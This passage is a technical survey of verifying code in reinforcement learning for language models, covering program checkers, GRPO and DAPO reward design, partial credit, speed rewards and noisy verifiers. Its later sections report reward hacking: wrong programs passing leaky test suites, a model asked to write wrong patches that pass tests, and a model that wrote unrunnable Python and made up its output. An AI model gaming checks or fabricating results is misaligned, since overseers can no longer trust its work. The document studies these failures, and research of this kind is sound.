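In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the idea of checking individual results. Their program checker receives a program and one input, and may run the program on other inputs. If the program is right everywhere, the checker must almost always accept. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must almost always report a bug. If the program is right on that input but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. Blum and Kannan required checking to take less time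 than solving the problem, so that the checker couldn't just be another copy of the solution.

One example concerns networks of points and lines. Two networks have the same shape if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose a program reports that networks G and H have different shapes. The checker secretly picks one of them, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the program whether the result has the same shape as G. If G and H differ, a correct program answers yes when the checker picked G and no when it picked H. If they have the same shape, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program has only a 50% chance of giving an answer consistent with its claim. Repeating the test makes a false claim very unlikely to pass.

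This works because the problem's symmetry connects its answer on one input to its answers on others. Sorting is even easier to check, since a program can confirm that the output is in order and contains the original elements. A contest problem with a similar structure could have such a checker, but someone would have to find the structure first, and most code has no obvious equivalent.

#### Tensor programs

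In *Mirage*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched for faster equivalents of a given GPU tensor program and checked them by random testing in finite fields. The test covers what they call LAX programs, which contain only division, exponentiation and multilinear operations such as matrix multiplication, with at most one exponentiation on any path from input to output. They applied the method to common building blocks of language models, including attention.

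Mirage replaces each number with a pair of random remainders, one modulo a prime *p* and the other modulo a prime *q* that divides *p* − 1. Both programs then run on the same pairs, adding, multiplying and dividing in the two finite fields. For the exponential function, Mirage picks a number ω whose *q*-th power is 1 modulo *p*, and raises it to the remainder modulo *q*. The result has no remainder modulo *q*, which a second exponentiation on the same path would need as its exponent. Since nothing is rounded, equivalent programs always match exactly and the test needs no tolerance.

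Every output of a LAX program is a sum of terms, each a fraction multiplied by an exponential. Let *k* be the number of terms in the difference between two programs, and *d* the highest degree of the polynomials in those terms. Wu and colleagues prove that if *dk*⁴ is less than *q*, two different programs pass a single test with probability at most about 1 − 1/*k*. With ten terms, around 140 tests would reduce the chance that two different programs pass every test to one in a million.

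The version Wu and colleagues built doesn't have this guarantee. To make the search fast, it uses *p* = 227 and *q* = 113 and runs only one test. With *q* that small, the condition on *dk*⁴ allows at most three terms, and three only if *d* is 1. They acknowledge that the theorem needs larger primes and repeated tests. They had seen no false acceptances in practice, and planned to run a fully guaranteed check on the best program at the end of each search.

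Even the full check would be difficult to use as a reward. Mirage tests a mathematical description of the program and then generates the GPU code from it, whereas a policy writes GPU code directly. The trainer would first have to extract the mathematics from that code, and the extracted version could leave out bugs such as missing synchronisation or 16-bit overflow. Mirage's test also can't handle ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because remainders have no natural division into positive and negative.

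### Why ordinary code lacks these guarantees

ReLU is a simple case of a branch, where a program does different things depending on a condition. With branches, a wrong program can differ from the reference on as few inputs as its author likes:

```
if x == 3735928559: return 0
return reference(x)
```

This program is wrong on at most one 32-bit input. A polynomial can represent the test `x == a`, but only if its degree is very high. Modulo a prime *p*, the expression 1 − (x − a)ᵖ⁻¹ equals 1 when *x* is *a* and 0 everywhere else. Its degree is *p* − 1, so the Schwartz–Zippel bound on the chance of passing is (*p* − 1)/*p*. This bound is correct but useless, since the program could still be wrong on as few as one in *p* inputs.

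Digital circuits have the same problem. Any combinational circuit is a polynomial in its input bits, but each bit has only two possible values. An AND gate with 32 inputs has degree 32, so the bound, which is the degree divided by the number of values each input can take, is 32/2, or 16. This is useless as a bound on a probability, which can never exceed 1. A rollout that always outputs 0 in place of this gate is wrong on only one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs.

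In 1953, Henry Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what the program computes and holds for some programs but not others. Equivalence to a reference is such a property, so no checker can decide it for every program. A perfect checker would also solve a problem that Alan Turing had already proved unsolvable, which is deciding whether any given program stops. Any program can be combined with the reference so that the program runs first and the reference runs second. The combination is equivalent to the reference exactly when the first program stops, so checking equivalence would reveal whether it stops.

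*The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem to support its view that a perfect verifier for coding agents isn't a realistic target. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) concludes that tools that search for an input on which two programs differ must either miss some differences or report some that don't exist.

The theorem does not rule out proofs of equivalence in the three settings here. It rules out one algorithm that works for all programs, but people can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent. It also applies only when programs can use unlimited memory. A Verilog module has a fixed number of bits, a KernelBench task fixes the shape of its inputs, and a contest problem limits both input size and running time. In principle, an algorithm could decide equivalence in each setting by trying every case. The practical obstacle is the number of cases, since a module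 with just 64 bits of memory can have 2⁶⁴ states. For Verilog, *VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts simulation with formal equivalence checkers, which reason about all input states symbolically instead of running them one by one, but need more computation.

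## Turning the verdict into a training signal

A verdict covers a whole program, but the policy generates that program one token at a time. The training algorithm therefore has to use a single number, often 1 or 0, to adjust the probability of every token.

### From reward to update

GRPO expresses each rollout's standing in its group as a number called the advantage. If the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a rollout with reward *r* has the advantage

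A = (r − μ) / σ.

Suppose the policy writes eight adders and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing adder has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65.

The update then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

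Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy writes program yᵢ for task x, and ∇ gives the direction that raises its logarithm fastest. A positive advantage makes the program more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same advantage. If a failing adder has nine good lines and one bad one, the update lowers the probability of all ten. Training can still work over many rollouts, because the good lines also appear in passing programs and the bad line mostly doesn't.

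Trainers often use one batch of rollouts for several updates, which could move the policy too far on the strength of a few samples. Zhu and colleagues use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that limits this. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. DAPO maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A),

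where "clip" replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearest limit. Once a token in a passing program has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε_high, raising its probability further gains nothing. DAPO makes ε_high larger than ε_low, so that unlikely tokens have more room to become common. (The formula that Zhu and colleagues print for the advantage subtracts the group's highest reward instead of its mean. This is presumably a misprint, since it would give every passing rollout an advantage of zero.)

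### Groups with identical rewards

If all eight adders pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

This happens often on hard tasks. If the policy solves a task with probability *p*, a group of *N* rollouts has identical rewards with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. At a 5% success rate, that probability is 66% for groups of eight and 44% for groups of sixteen. At a 1% success rate, it is 92% and 85%. Very easy tasks waste just as many groups, because the formula gives the same result for a 95% success rate as for 5%.

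One way to get fewer groups with identical rewards is to sample more rollouts per task, as Chambon and colleagues did when 40–50% of their groups had this problem early in training. But each batch then covers fewer tasks.

DAPO instead discards these groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. This makes every update useful, but it's hard to know how many groups to generate. Generating too few requires another round of sampling, and generating too many wastes the extras. The problem gets worse during training, as there are more tasks that the policy solves on every attempt.

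Zhu and colleagues adjust the number of groups the policy generates during training. They divide the batch size by the lowest share of mixed groups seen so far. If an update needs 128 mixed groups and the lowest share is a half, the policy generates 256 groups next time. This made training 1.04 times as fast before step 150 and 1.44 times as fast afterwards, or 1.25 times overall. The adjustment doesn't change which groups are eligible for an update, so it shouldn't affect what the policy learns.

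None of this helps with a task that the policy never solves, since DAPO discards every group for that task. To learn from those groups, the trainer has to give some wrong programs a higher reward than others.

### Rewards for reaching a later stage

A program may fail to compile, crash, or run and give the wrong output. Trainers have long given partial credit based on how far a program gets, as Shojaee and colleagues did in 2023. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale to train a model to write fast programs, and *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses one for contest problems.

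| Outcome | Shojaee and colleagues | Jing and colleagues | Sijwali and Saha |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doesn't compile or parse | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Prints a wrong answer | −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Passes every test | 1 | at least 0.15 | 1 |

The reward scale in the last column is risky because a one-line program that prints "hello" earns 0.6, and solving the whole problem adds only 0.4. Sijwali and Saha sensibly wanted to train a small model to print its answer, which it often failed to do. In a trial of 20 tasks, one program passed at least one test after training, compared with none before, which is too little evidence to tell whether the scale helped.

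Jing and colleagues keep the rewards for failure small and leave a gap below the lowest reward for a correct program. This protects correct programs when a group contains some, but GRPO's division by σ removes the protection when it contains none. Suppose six of eight rollouts fail to compile and two give wrong output, giving rewards of six 0s and two 0.10s. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the two wrong programs each have an advantage of +1.73, the same as the two correct adders had. The update pushes the policy as strongly towards programs that compile and give wrong output as it would towards correct ones.

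Some trainers subtract the mean but don't divide by σ. Chambon and colleagues do this partly so that a single chance difference in measured speed doesn't have too much influence. Without the division, the wrong programs in the example above would have an advantage of 0.075, compared with 0.75 for the correct adders.

It's unclear how much the staged rewards helped in *RLPF*. Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks and tested it on 306 others. The share of correct programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6% with the full reward, but only to 39.5% when they removed the stages. However, a plain reward for correctness, which has no stages either, reached 50.0%. Removing either of two small bonuses for speed also reduced the share to about 40%. Effects this large from small changes may partly reflect variation between training runs. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't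 show that each component is necessary.

### Rewards for the share of tests passed

Another form of partial credit is the share of tests that a program passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with an all-or-nothing reward in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on 3,521 contest-style problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and changed only the reward. They repeated the comparison for one model with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

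The table gives the percentage of 403 test problems solved, averaged over repeated samples.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, share of tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
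| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards gave nearly the same results with one attempt, except for Qwen3-4B, where all-or-nothing was better. With 16 attempts, all-or-nothing was about two points better in every case. In the main GRPO experiment, partial credit sped up learning at first, but the advantage disappeared later. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing after a third of training.

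The partial rewards gave the algorithm finer distinctions between programs. Among groups whose rewards weren't all the same, 77.5% had at least three different values. Li and colleagues then tested whether the updates pushed the policy in the right direction. They took 392 tasks for which no rollout in the group was fully correct, and obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model. They made one small update using the partial rewards and measured whether the policy became more likely to write the correct solution. The change was close to zero. When they added a correct program to the group, the same kind of update produced a clear increase.

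The share of tests passed can be a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. One task asks for a matrix in which each element is the product of all the other elements, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the elements together and then divided by each one. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time on the rest because the numbers became so large. Another program used a more promising approach but failed more tests because of a logical error. The training update made the first approach more likely and the second less likely, although the second program was easier to repair.

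A language model judged which wrong programs needed only a small repair and which used the wrong approach. In 57.4% of the 392 tasks, at least one program with the wrong approach had a positive advantage while one that needed only a small repair had a negative advantage. This result depends on the model's judgment, and the earlier measurement used only one of many possible correct solutions per task, but both results fit the scores in the table.

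A circuit checker that based the reward on the share of matching outputs would have the same problem, because the earlier timer that never raised its alarm would receive 99.8% of the full reward.

### Rewards that don't run the program

When hardly any rollouts pass, a reward that ignores the tests can do better than one based on them. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian et al., 2026) compared five rewards on two diffusion models, which write code by filling in masked text over several passes instead of from left to right. The rewards were for producing any code, producing code that parses, scoring well on Pylint (a style and error checker), resembling a known solution, and passing tests.

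DiffuCoder scored 67.1% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, when trained with the Pylint reward, compared with 53.9% with the test-based reward. On the harder contest problems of LiveCodeBench, the scores were closer, at 15.5% with Pylint and 14.9% with tests. Using Pylint also cut the time per rollout by about 9%, because it didn't need to run the tests.

Pylint can't determine whether an adder should wrap or saturate, so this result doesn't make it a good judge of correctness. The better explanation is that the test-based reward provided almost no signal. Ouyang and colleagues show that it stayed near zero throughout training, and a reward for producing any code at all reached 65.2% on HumanEval, almost as high as Pylint's result. The results also varied between models. For the other model, Dream-Coder, the Pylint reward gave 4.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 8.1% for producing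 any code and 3.6% for passing tests.

The case for partial credit is therefore strongest when the policy almost never succeeds, since an all-or-nothing reward then gives it almost nothing to learn from. But partial credit is also most likely to teach such a policy the wrong thing, because its groups contain few correct programs to outweigh the wrong ones. Where possible, it seems better to start with a policy that already solves some of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues did this by first training their model to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and an all-or-nothing reward then worked well.

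### Partial credit for single output signals

Circuits allow more careful partial credit. A Verilog module often has several outputs, and much of its code describes separate wires and gates that operate in parallel, so one output can be completely right even when another is wrong. *QiMeng-SALV* rewards only the correct part of a faulty module.

Suppose the saturating adder also needs an output called `overflow`, which is 1 when the sum doesn't fit in eight bits. One rollout contains these lines:

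```
wire [8:0] total = a + b;
assign overflow = total[8];
assign sum = total[7:0];
```

The ninth bit of `total` is 1 exactly when the sum overflows, so `overflow` is right. But `sum` wraps instead of saturating, so the module as a whole fails. *QiMeng-SALV* handles such a module in four steps:

1. **Compare each output with the reference.** The policy writes five modules for each task, and the checker runs them and the reference on the same random inputs. An output counts as correct only if it matches on every input. Here `overflow` passes and `sum` fails.
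2. **Form a pair.** The method looks for another module that gets `overflow` wrong, perhaps because it reads bit 7 instead of bit 8. The first module becomes the preferred one for this signal, even though neither module has to be correct overall.
3. **Trace the code.** Yosys parses each module into a syntax tree, which shows which signals depend on which. Working backwards from `overflow`, the method keeps the line that assigns it and the line that defines `total`. It leaves out the line that assigns `sum`.
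4. **Update only those tokens.** Training makes the kept lines of the preferred module more likely, and the corresponding lines of the other module less likely.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of from numerical rewards. Let π₀ be a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. For the preferred module, define

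G₊ = Σ log(π(token) / π₀(token)),

where the sum covers only the tokens in the traced code. G₊ is positive if the policy has become more likely to write that code. G₋ is the same sum for the traced code of the other module. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

log(1 + exp(−β(G₊ − G₋))).

The loss falls as G₊ rises relative to G₋, and the constant β controls how strongly it responds to the difference. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula but sums over all the tokens, so it would also have made the faulty `sum` line more likely.

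If both modules begin with the same correct definition of `total`, its tokens add the same amount to G₊ and G₋ and cancel out. The update then concentrates on the choice between bit 8 and bit 7, where the two modules differ.

Rewarding each output that matches on every test input is much safer than rewarding the share of tests passed. A program that passes 84% of its tests may need a completely different algorithm, whereas an `overflow` output that matches on every input is already correct, apart from any rare bug that the random inputs miss. The method gives no partial credit for a module with only one output, and it would be hard to apply to a contest program, where almost every line may affect the single answer.

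*QiMeng-SALV* trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. On RTLLM v1.1, a set of 29 Verilog design tasks, the model's success rate on one attempt rose from 30.1% to 48.3% after supervised training, and to 62.6% after the signal-level stage. On the 50 tasks of RTLLM v2.0, it rose from 33.2% to 50.4%, and then to 62.0%.

Ordinary DPO would have produced part of the last gain. Using only pairs in which the preferred module was fully correct, it reached 57.4% on v1.1. Adding pairs with partly correct modules reduced this to 55.3%, presumably because the update also rewarded their mistakes. Restricting the update to the traced code raised the score to 62.6%. The pattern was the same on v2.0. However, when training used only the partly correct modules, tracing raised the score only from 56.0% to 56.6% on v1.1 and slightly lowered it on v2.0. The method looks promising, but the size of its advantage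 is uncertain because there were so few test tasks.

### Adding speed once the program is correct

For GPU kernels and many contest problems, a program has to be fast as well as correct. If a reward for speed is added to the reward for correctness, a wrong program can still earn the speed reward. It can easily be faster than any correct program, for example by printing 0 without reading its input.

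Suppose a program gets one point for being correct and one for being fast. A fast wrong program then earns as much as a slow correct one. On a hard task where no rollout is correct, the fast wrong programs have the highest rewards in the group, so the update makes them more likely.

In DMC-Optim, their collection of contest problems, Chambon and colleagues give a program a reward of −1 if its answer is wrong, however fast it runs. If the program is correct, they compare its running time on the larger inputs with those of human solutions.

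They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with several rewards. During training, a program counted as fast if it ranked in the top 30% of human solutions. The table shows the percentage of programs that were correct, and the percentage that were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correctness only, with the same tests | 46.9 | 20.6 |
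| Full reward only if correct and fast, otherwise nothing extra | 46.2 | 31.3 |
| Some reward if correct, more if also fast | 47.6 | 29.8 |
| Separate rewards for correctness and speed, added together | 35.8 | 25.4 |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both gated rewards made the programs faster without much effect on correctness. Summing separate rewards lowered correctness by about 11 points, and rewarding speed alone left the policy unable to solve anything. With a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, summing the rewards reduced correctness much less, to 68.3% compared with 70.2% for the strictest gate. Wrong programs probably had less influence because this model wrote fewer of them.

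Restricting the speed reward to correct programs isn't enough by itself. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded correct programs according to their average running time, the share in the faster half rose only to 21.7%, and correctness fell to 43.1%. Grading speed more finely also did worse than using a simple threshold, which they attribute to noise in the timings. A threshold ignores small differences in time unless a program is close to the cutoff.

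Jing and colleagues use a different scale because their tasks vary widely in running time. They measure how much each rollout closes the gap between a slow baseline and an expert's program. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program takes 2 and the rollout takes 4, the rollout has closed 75% of the gap. They add small bonuses for beating the baseline and matching the expert. After this training, 15% of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 37% after training for correctness alone.

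A speed requirement can also make easy tasks useful again. If all 16 rollouts are correct, a reward for correctness alone gives them identical scores, but some may be faster than others. Chambon and colleagues had to skip 10% fewer batches with the 32-billion-parameter model when they added the requirement.

On LiveCodeBench, which draws its problems from another source, the same model's success rate fell from 56.4% with standard training to 53.9% with the strict speed requirement. But its typical correct program was faster than the standard model's on 83% of the problems compared. These speed measurements are valid only if the timed programs actually do the task, and a policy can also get high speeds by cheating.

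### What the training achieved and what it cost

Zhu and colleagues' Verilog model shows how much an all-or-nothing reward can raise success rates. The table gives single-attempt success rates from 2025, with the model's teacher, DeepSeek-R1, in the last column for comparison.

| Benchmark | Original 7B model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
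| RTLLM v1.1 | 32.2% | 57.4% | 72.9% | 64.8% |
| RTLLM v2 | 36.1% | 57.2% | 68.0% | 64.7% |
| VerilogEval v2, from a specification | 31.3% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 77.5% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, but reinforcement learning took the model past its much larger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on both versions of RTLLM. Imitation alone would have been unlikely to do this, so the reward evidently contributed something more. The gain on VerilogEval was much smaller, and the model stayed well behind its teacher there. RTLLM v1.1 is also small, so the 15.5-point gain on it amounts to between four and five tasks.

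The trained model needs many tokens to reason. When Zhu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, it solved only 7.1% of RTLLM v1.1, compared with 29.0% for DeepSeek-R1. It overtook DeepSeek-R1 only with a longer limit. The scores are useful for judging what the reward added to one small model, but not how well current models write Verilog, because all the models compared are now old.

Training took about 2,656 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. Imitation used eight GPUs for 78 hours, and reinforcement learning used 16 GPUs for 127 hours, or about three quarters of the total. At 15 modules per second, the checker was probably fast enough not to dominate the running time. Reinforcement learning ran for 300 steps with a batch size of 128. If each batch had 128 tasks with 16 rollouts each, the updates used about 614,000 rollouts, which the checker could process in just over 11 hours. Discarded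 groups would add to that time.

Checking takes a larger share of training time when the tests have to measure speed. Chambon and colleagues found that training took about 25% longer with their larger test set than with the original contest tests. With the larger set, adding the speed reward changed training time by less than 5%.

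## What wrong verdicts do to training

Training on a false acceptance makes the model more likely to write a wrong program, and training on a false rejection makes it less likely to write a correct one. How much this matters depends largely on whether the errors are random or affect the same kinds of program every time.

### Random errors

Suppose the checker accepts a wrong program with probability *a* and rejects a correct one with probability *b*, regardless of what else is in the program. Let *r* be the reward a perfect checker would give, either 1 or 0. A correct program then earns 1 − *b* on average, and a wrong one earns *a*. One formula covers both:

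expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)·r.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant *a* and leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a checker that is more likely to accept a wrong program than a correct one.

Zhu and colleagues' Verilog checker missed 35% of planted bugs, which were meant to be subtle, and rejected 0.3% of correct modules, so its J was about 0.65. If its errors were random, the training signal would be weaker but would still favor correct modules on average.

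Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over many updates. Let *p* be the probability that the policy writes a wrong program for a task, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Correct programs have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones. In the simplest version of their model, with small updates and no sampling noise, *p* changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

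where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong programs die out. If it's negative, they take over, and if it's zero, nothing changes on average. Random errors therefore change how fast the policy learns, but not where it ends up, as long as J stays positive.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at fixed rates. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved in one attempt after 1,410 updates. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of them.

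| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Solved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning went in the predicted direction. But training stopped before the noisy runs caught up with the clean one, so the experiment doesn't show that they would.

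False acceptances also did more harm than false rejections in the two runs with a J of 0.3. This may be because they weaken the signal J/σ more. When most programs are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones makes the rewards vary much more than rejecting 70% of the few correct ones, so σ is larger. For a task that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 0.68 with the false acceptances and 1.56 with the false rejections. The difference is smaller but in the same direction for groups of eight, the size used here.

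Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a larger model could tolerate a lot of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. With probability *q*, they reversed every test result for a whole group of 16 rollouts. This changes each advantage A to −A, so the expected advantage is

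(1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A,

which points the right way as long as *q* is below one half.

Without noise, the model scored 0.890 out of 1 on 90 held-out tasks. At every noise level tested up to 20%, the average score was within 1 point (0.01) of that, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 at 20% noise, and from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 2.7 at 5% noise, so the data don't rule out a loss of several points even at 5%.

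Performance fell substantially at higher noise levels. The best score in a run was 8.3 points lower at 40% noise (interval 3.0 to 13.7) and 30.1 points lower at 50% (12.2 to 48.1). Even at 50%, the model did better than before training, probably because a separate penalty for leaving out the code block was never flipped. Some of the improvement at lower noise levels may also have come from better formatting.

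The way errors are grouped also matters. With 10% noise, the best score averaged 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues flipped all the verdicts in a group together and 0.864 when they flipped each rollout's verdict separately, compared with 0.900 without noise. GRPO learns by comparing rollouts within a group. Flipping whole groups leaves 90% of them untouched, while flipping verdicts separately puts at least one wrong verdict in about 81% of groups of 16. They ran the experiment with separate flips only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

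Some models also tolerate wrong verdicts much less well than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment on maths problems in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%.

### Errors that repeat

When a checker runs programs on sampled inputs, its errors are mostly systematic. Some wrong programs fail so rarely that they pass nearly every time, so whether a wrong program gets the reward depends mostly on the program rather than on which inputs are drawn. Stored tests use the same inputs every time, so the result depends only on the program.

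Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one correct program, three wrong ones that the checker accepts, and four wrong ones that it rejects. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted program has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one has −1, which means three quarters of the positive credit goes to wrong code.

The false-acceptance rate is 3/7 and there are no false rejections, so J is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the errors were random, that J would be good enough. The seven wrong programs have an average advantage of −1/7, and the checker would accept different ones each time, so all of them would gradually become less likely. But if the checker accepts the same three every time, those three become more likely as fast as the correct one does.

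Suppose the eight programs start out equally likely and training continues until the four rejected ones have disappeared. The correct program then makes up a quarter of the policy's output, up from an eighth. Every rollout passes, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. The average reward is 100%, even though 75% of the programs it writes are wrong. The false-acceptance rate has risen from 3/7 to 1, and J has fallen to 0. Measuring J before training would not have revealed this, because training changed that rate.

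In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of outcome in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Ordinary code can check these answers perfectly, so they could introduce one kind of checking error at a time and still measure true accuracy. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

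Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Repeated false acceptances did more damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer within a set relative error of the right one. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and accuracy levelled off well below that of the clean run, much as in the group of eight.

In other versions, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model started its responses with it and then usually did the sum correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

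To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. They measured how common each phrase was before training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common phrase made accuracy collapse if the phrase went with wrong answers, but accuracy usually levelled off if it went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to disappear before the model learned to use them.

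The initial error rate therefore predicted the damage poorly. In one comparison, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, either above or below it. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers, yet accuracy ended up lower than when the checker accepted near misses on both sides, especially for OLMo3-7B. The one-sided reward probably pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

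Egashira and colleagues also used the perfect checker on only some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the levelling off, but preventing the collapse took one step in two. When a thorough check takes too long to run on every rollout, trainers could likewise run it on only some steps, although it would still make errors.

These results show what repeated errors can do, but not how often this happens when training on code. The near misses are fairly similar to the errors a checker accepts when its tolerance is too loose for a GPU kernel. The keywords are a less natural comparison, because a checker that only compares outputs would not accept a program for containing a certain word.

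### Training on a leaky test suite

Some real test suites accept wrong programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write wrong patches that would still pass the tests for real bug reports. The first version of the audit found that 25 to 28.5% of tasks accepted a wrong solution, and other papers still quote those figures.

Rajan has since revised these figures by running each patch alongside the known correct fix to see whether the two behave differently. On three of the 14 suspect tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the only patches that passed were equivalent to the correct fix. That leaves 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. When a stronger model wrote the patches, the rate rose to 57.8%. In a second collection, R2E-Gym, the count is between two and four of 16 tasks.

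These rates measure how often a model can cheat the tests when asked to. Ordinary attempts are wrong less often. Rajan examined 873 patches that differed from the known fix but had passed their tests and become training data for another model. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such tasks, which the audit did not do. The main comparisons and the criteria for judging them were preregistered, that is, fixed before the results were known. The experiment used 250 MBPP tasks, which come with about three tests each. The later MBPP+ project had generated about 105 extra tests per task. One set of runs used the original tests as the reward, the other used only the extra tests, and everything else was the same.

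Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, five times with each reward, for 400 steps per run, and then evaluated both sets of runs with the extra tests for 292 held-out tasks. The models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the preregistered limit of 1.5 points for calling the effect small.

That bound is less reassuring given that training raised the scores by only about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain. The original tests also inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so the reward alone would have greatly overstated progress.

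#### What the reward paid for

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rollouts from the main model that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. About 48% contained real bugs (interval 36% to 61%). The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an invalid input. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the human reviewer found more of these cases. For two other models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, the shares were 45% and 63%, though the Llama figure was checked less thoroughly.

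An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, where these false acceptances would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were falsely accepted during training. The correlation was 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models.

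The errors were also highly concentrated. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false acceptances. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed, all of the positive credit went to programs that failed the extra tests.

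#### Selecting old mistakes or teaching new ones

Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the models were already making and didn't teach them new ones. False acceptances made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the start and end of training, except for DeepSeek-Coder, where the share fell. On the tasks with the most persistent errors, the untrained models produced the same wrong outputs as the trained ones. The models also didn't settle on one trick, since all 55 buggy programs were different on the task with the most such bugs.

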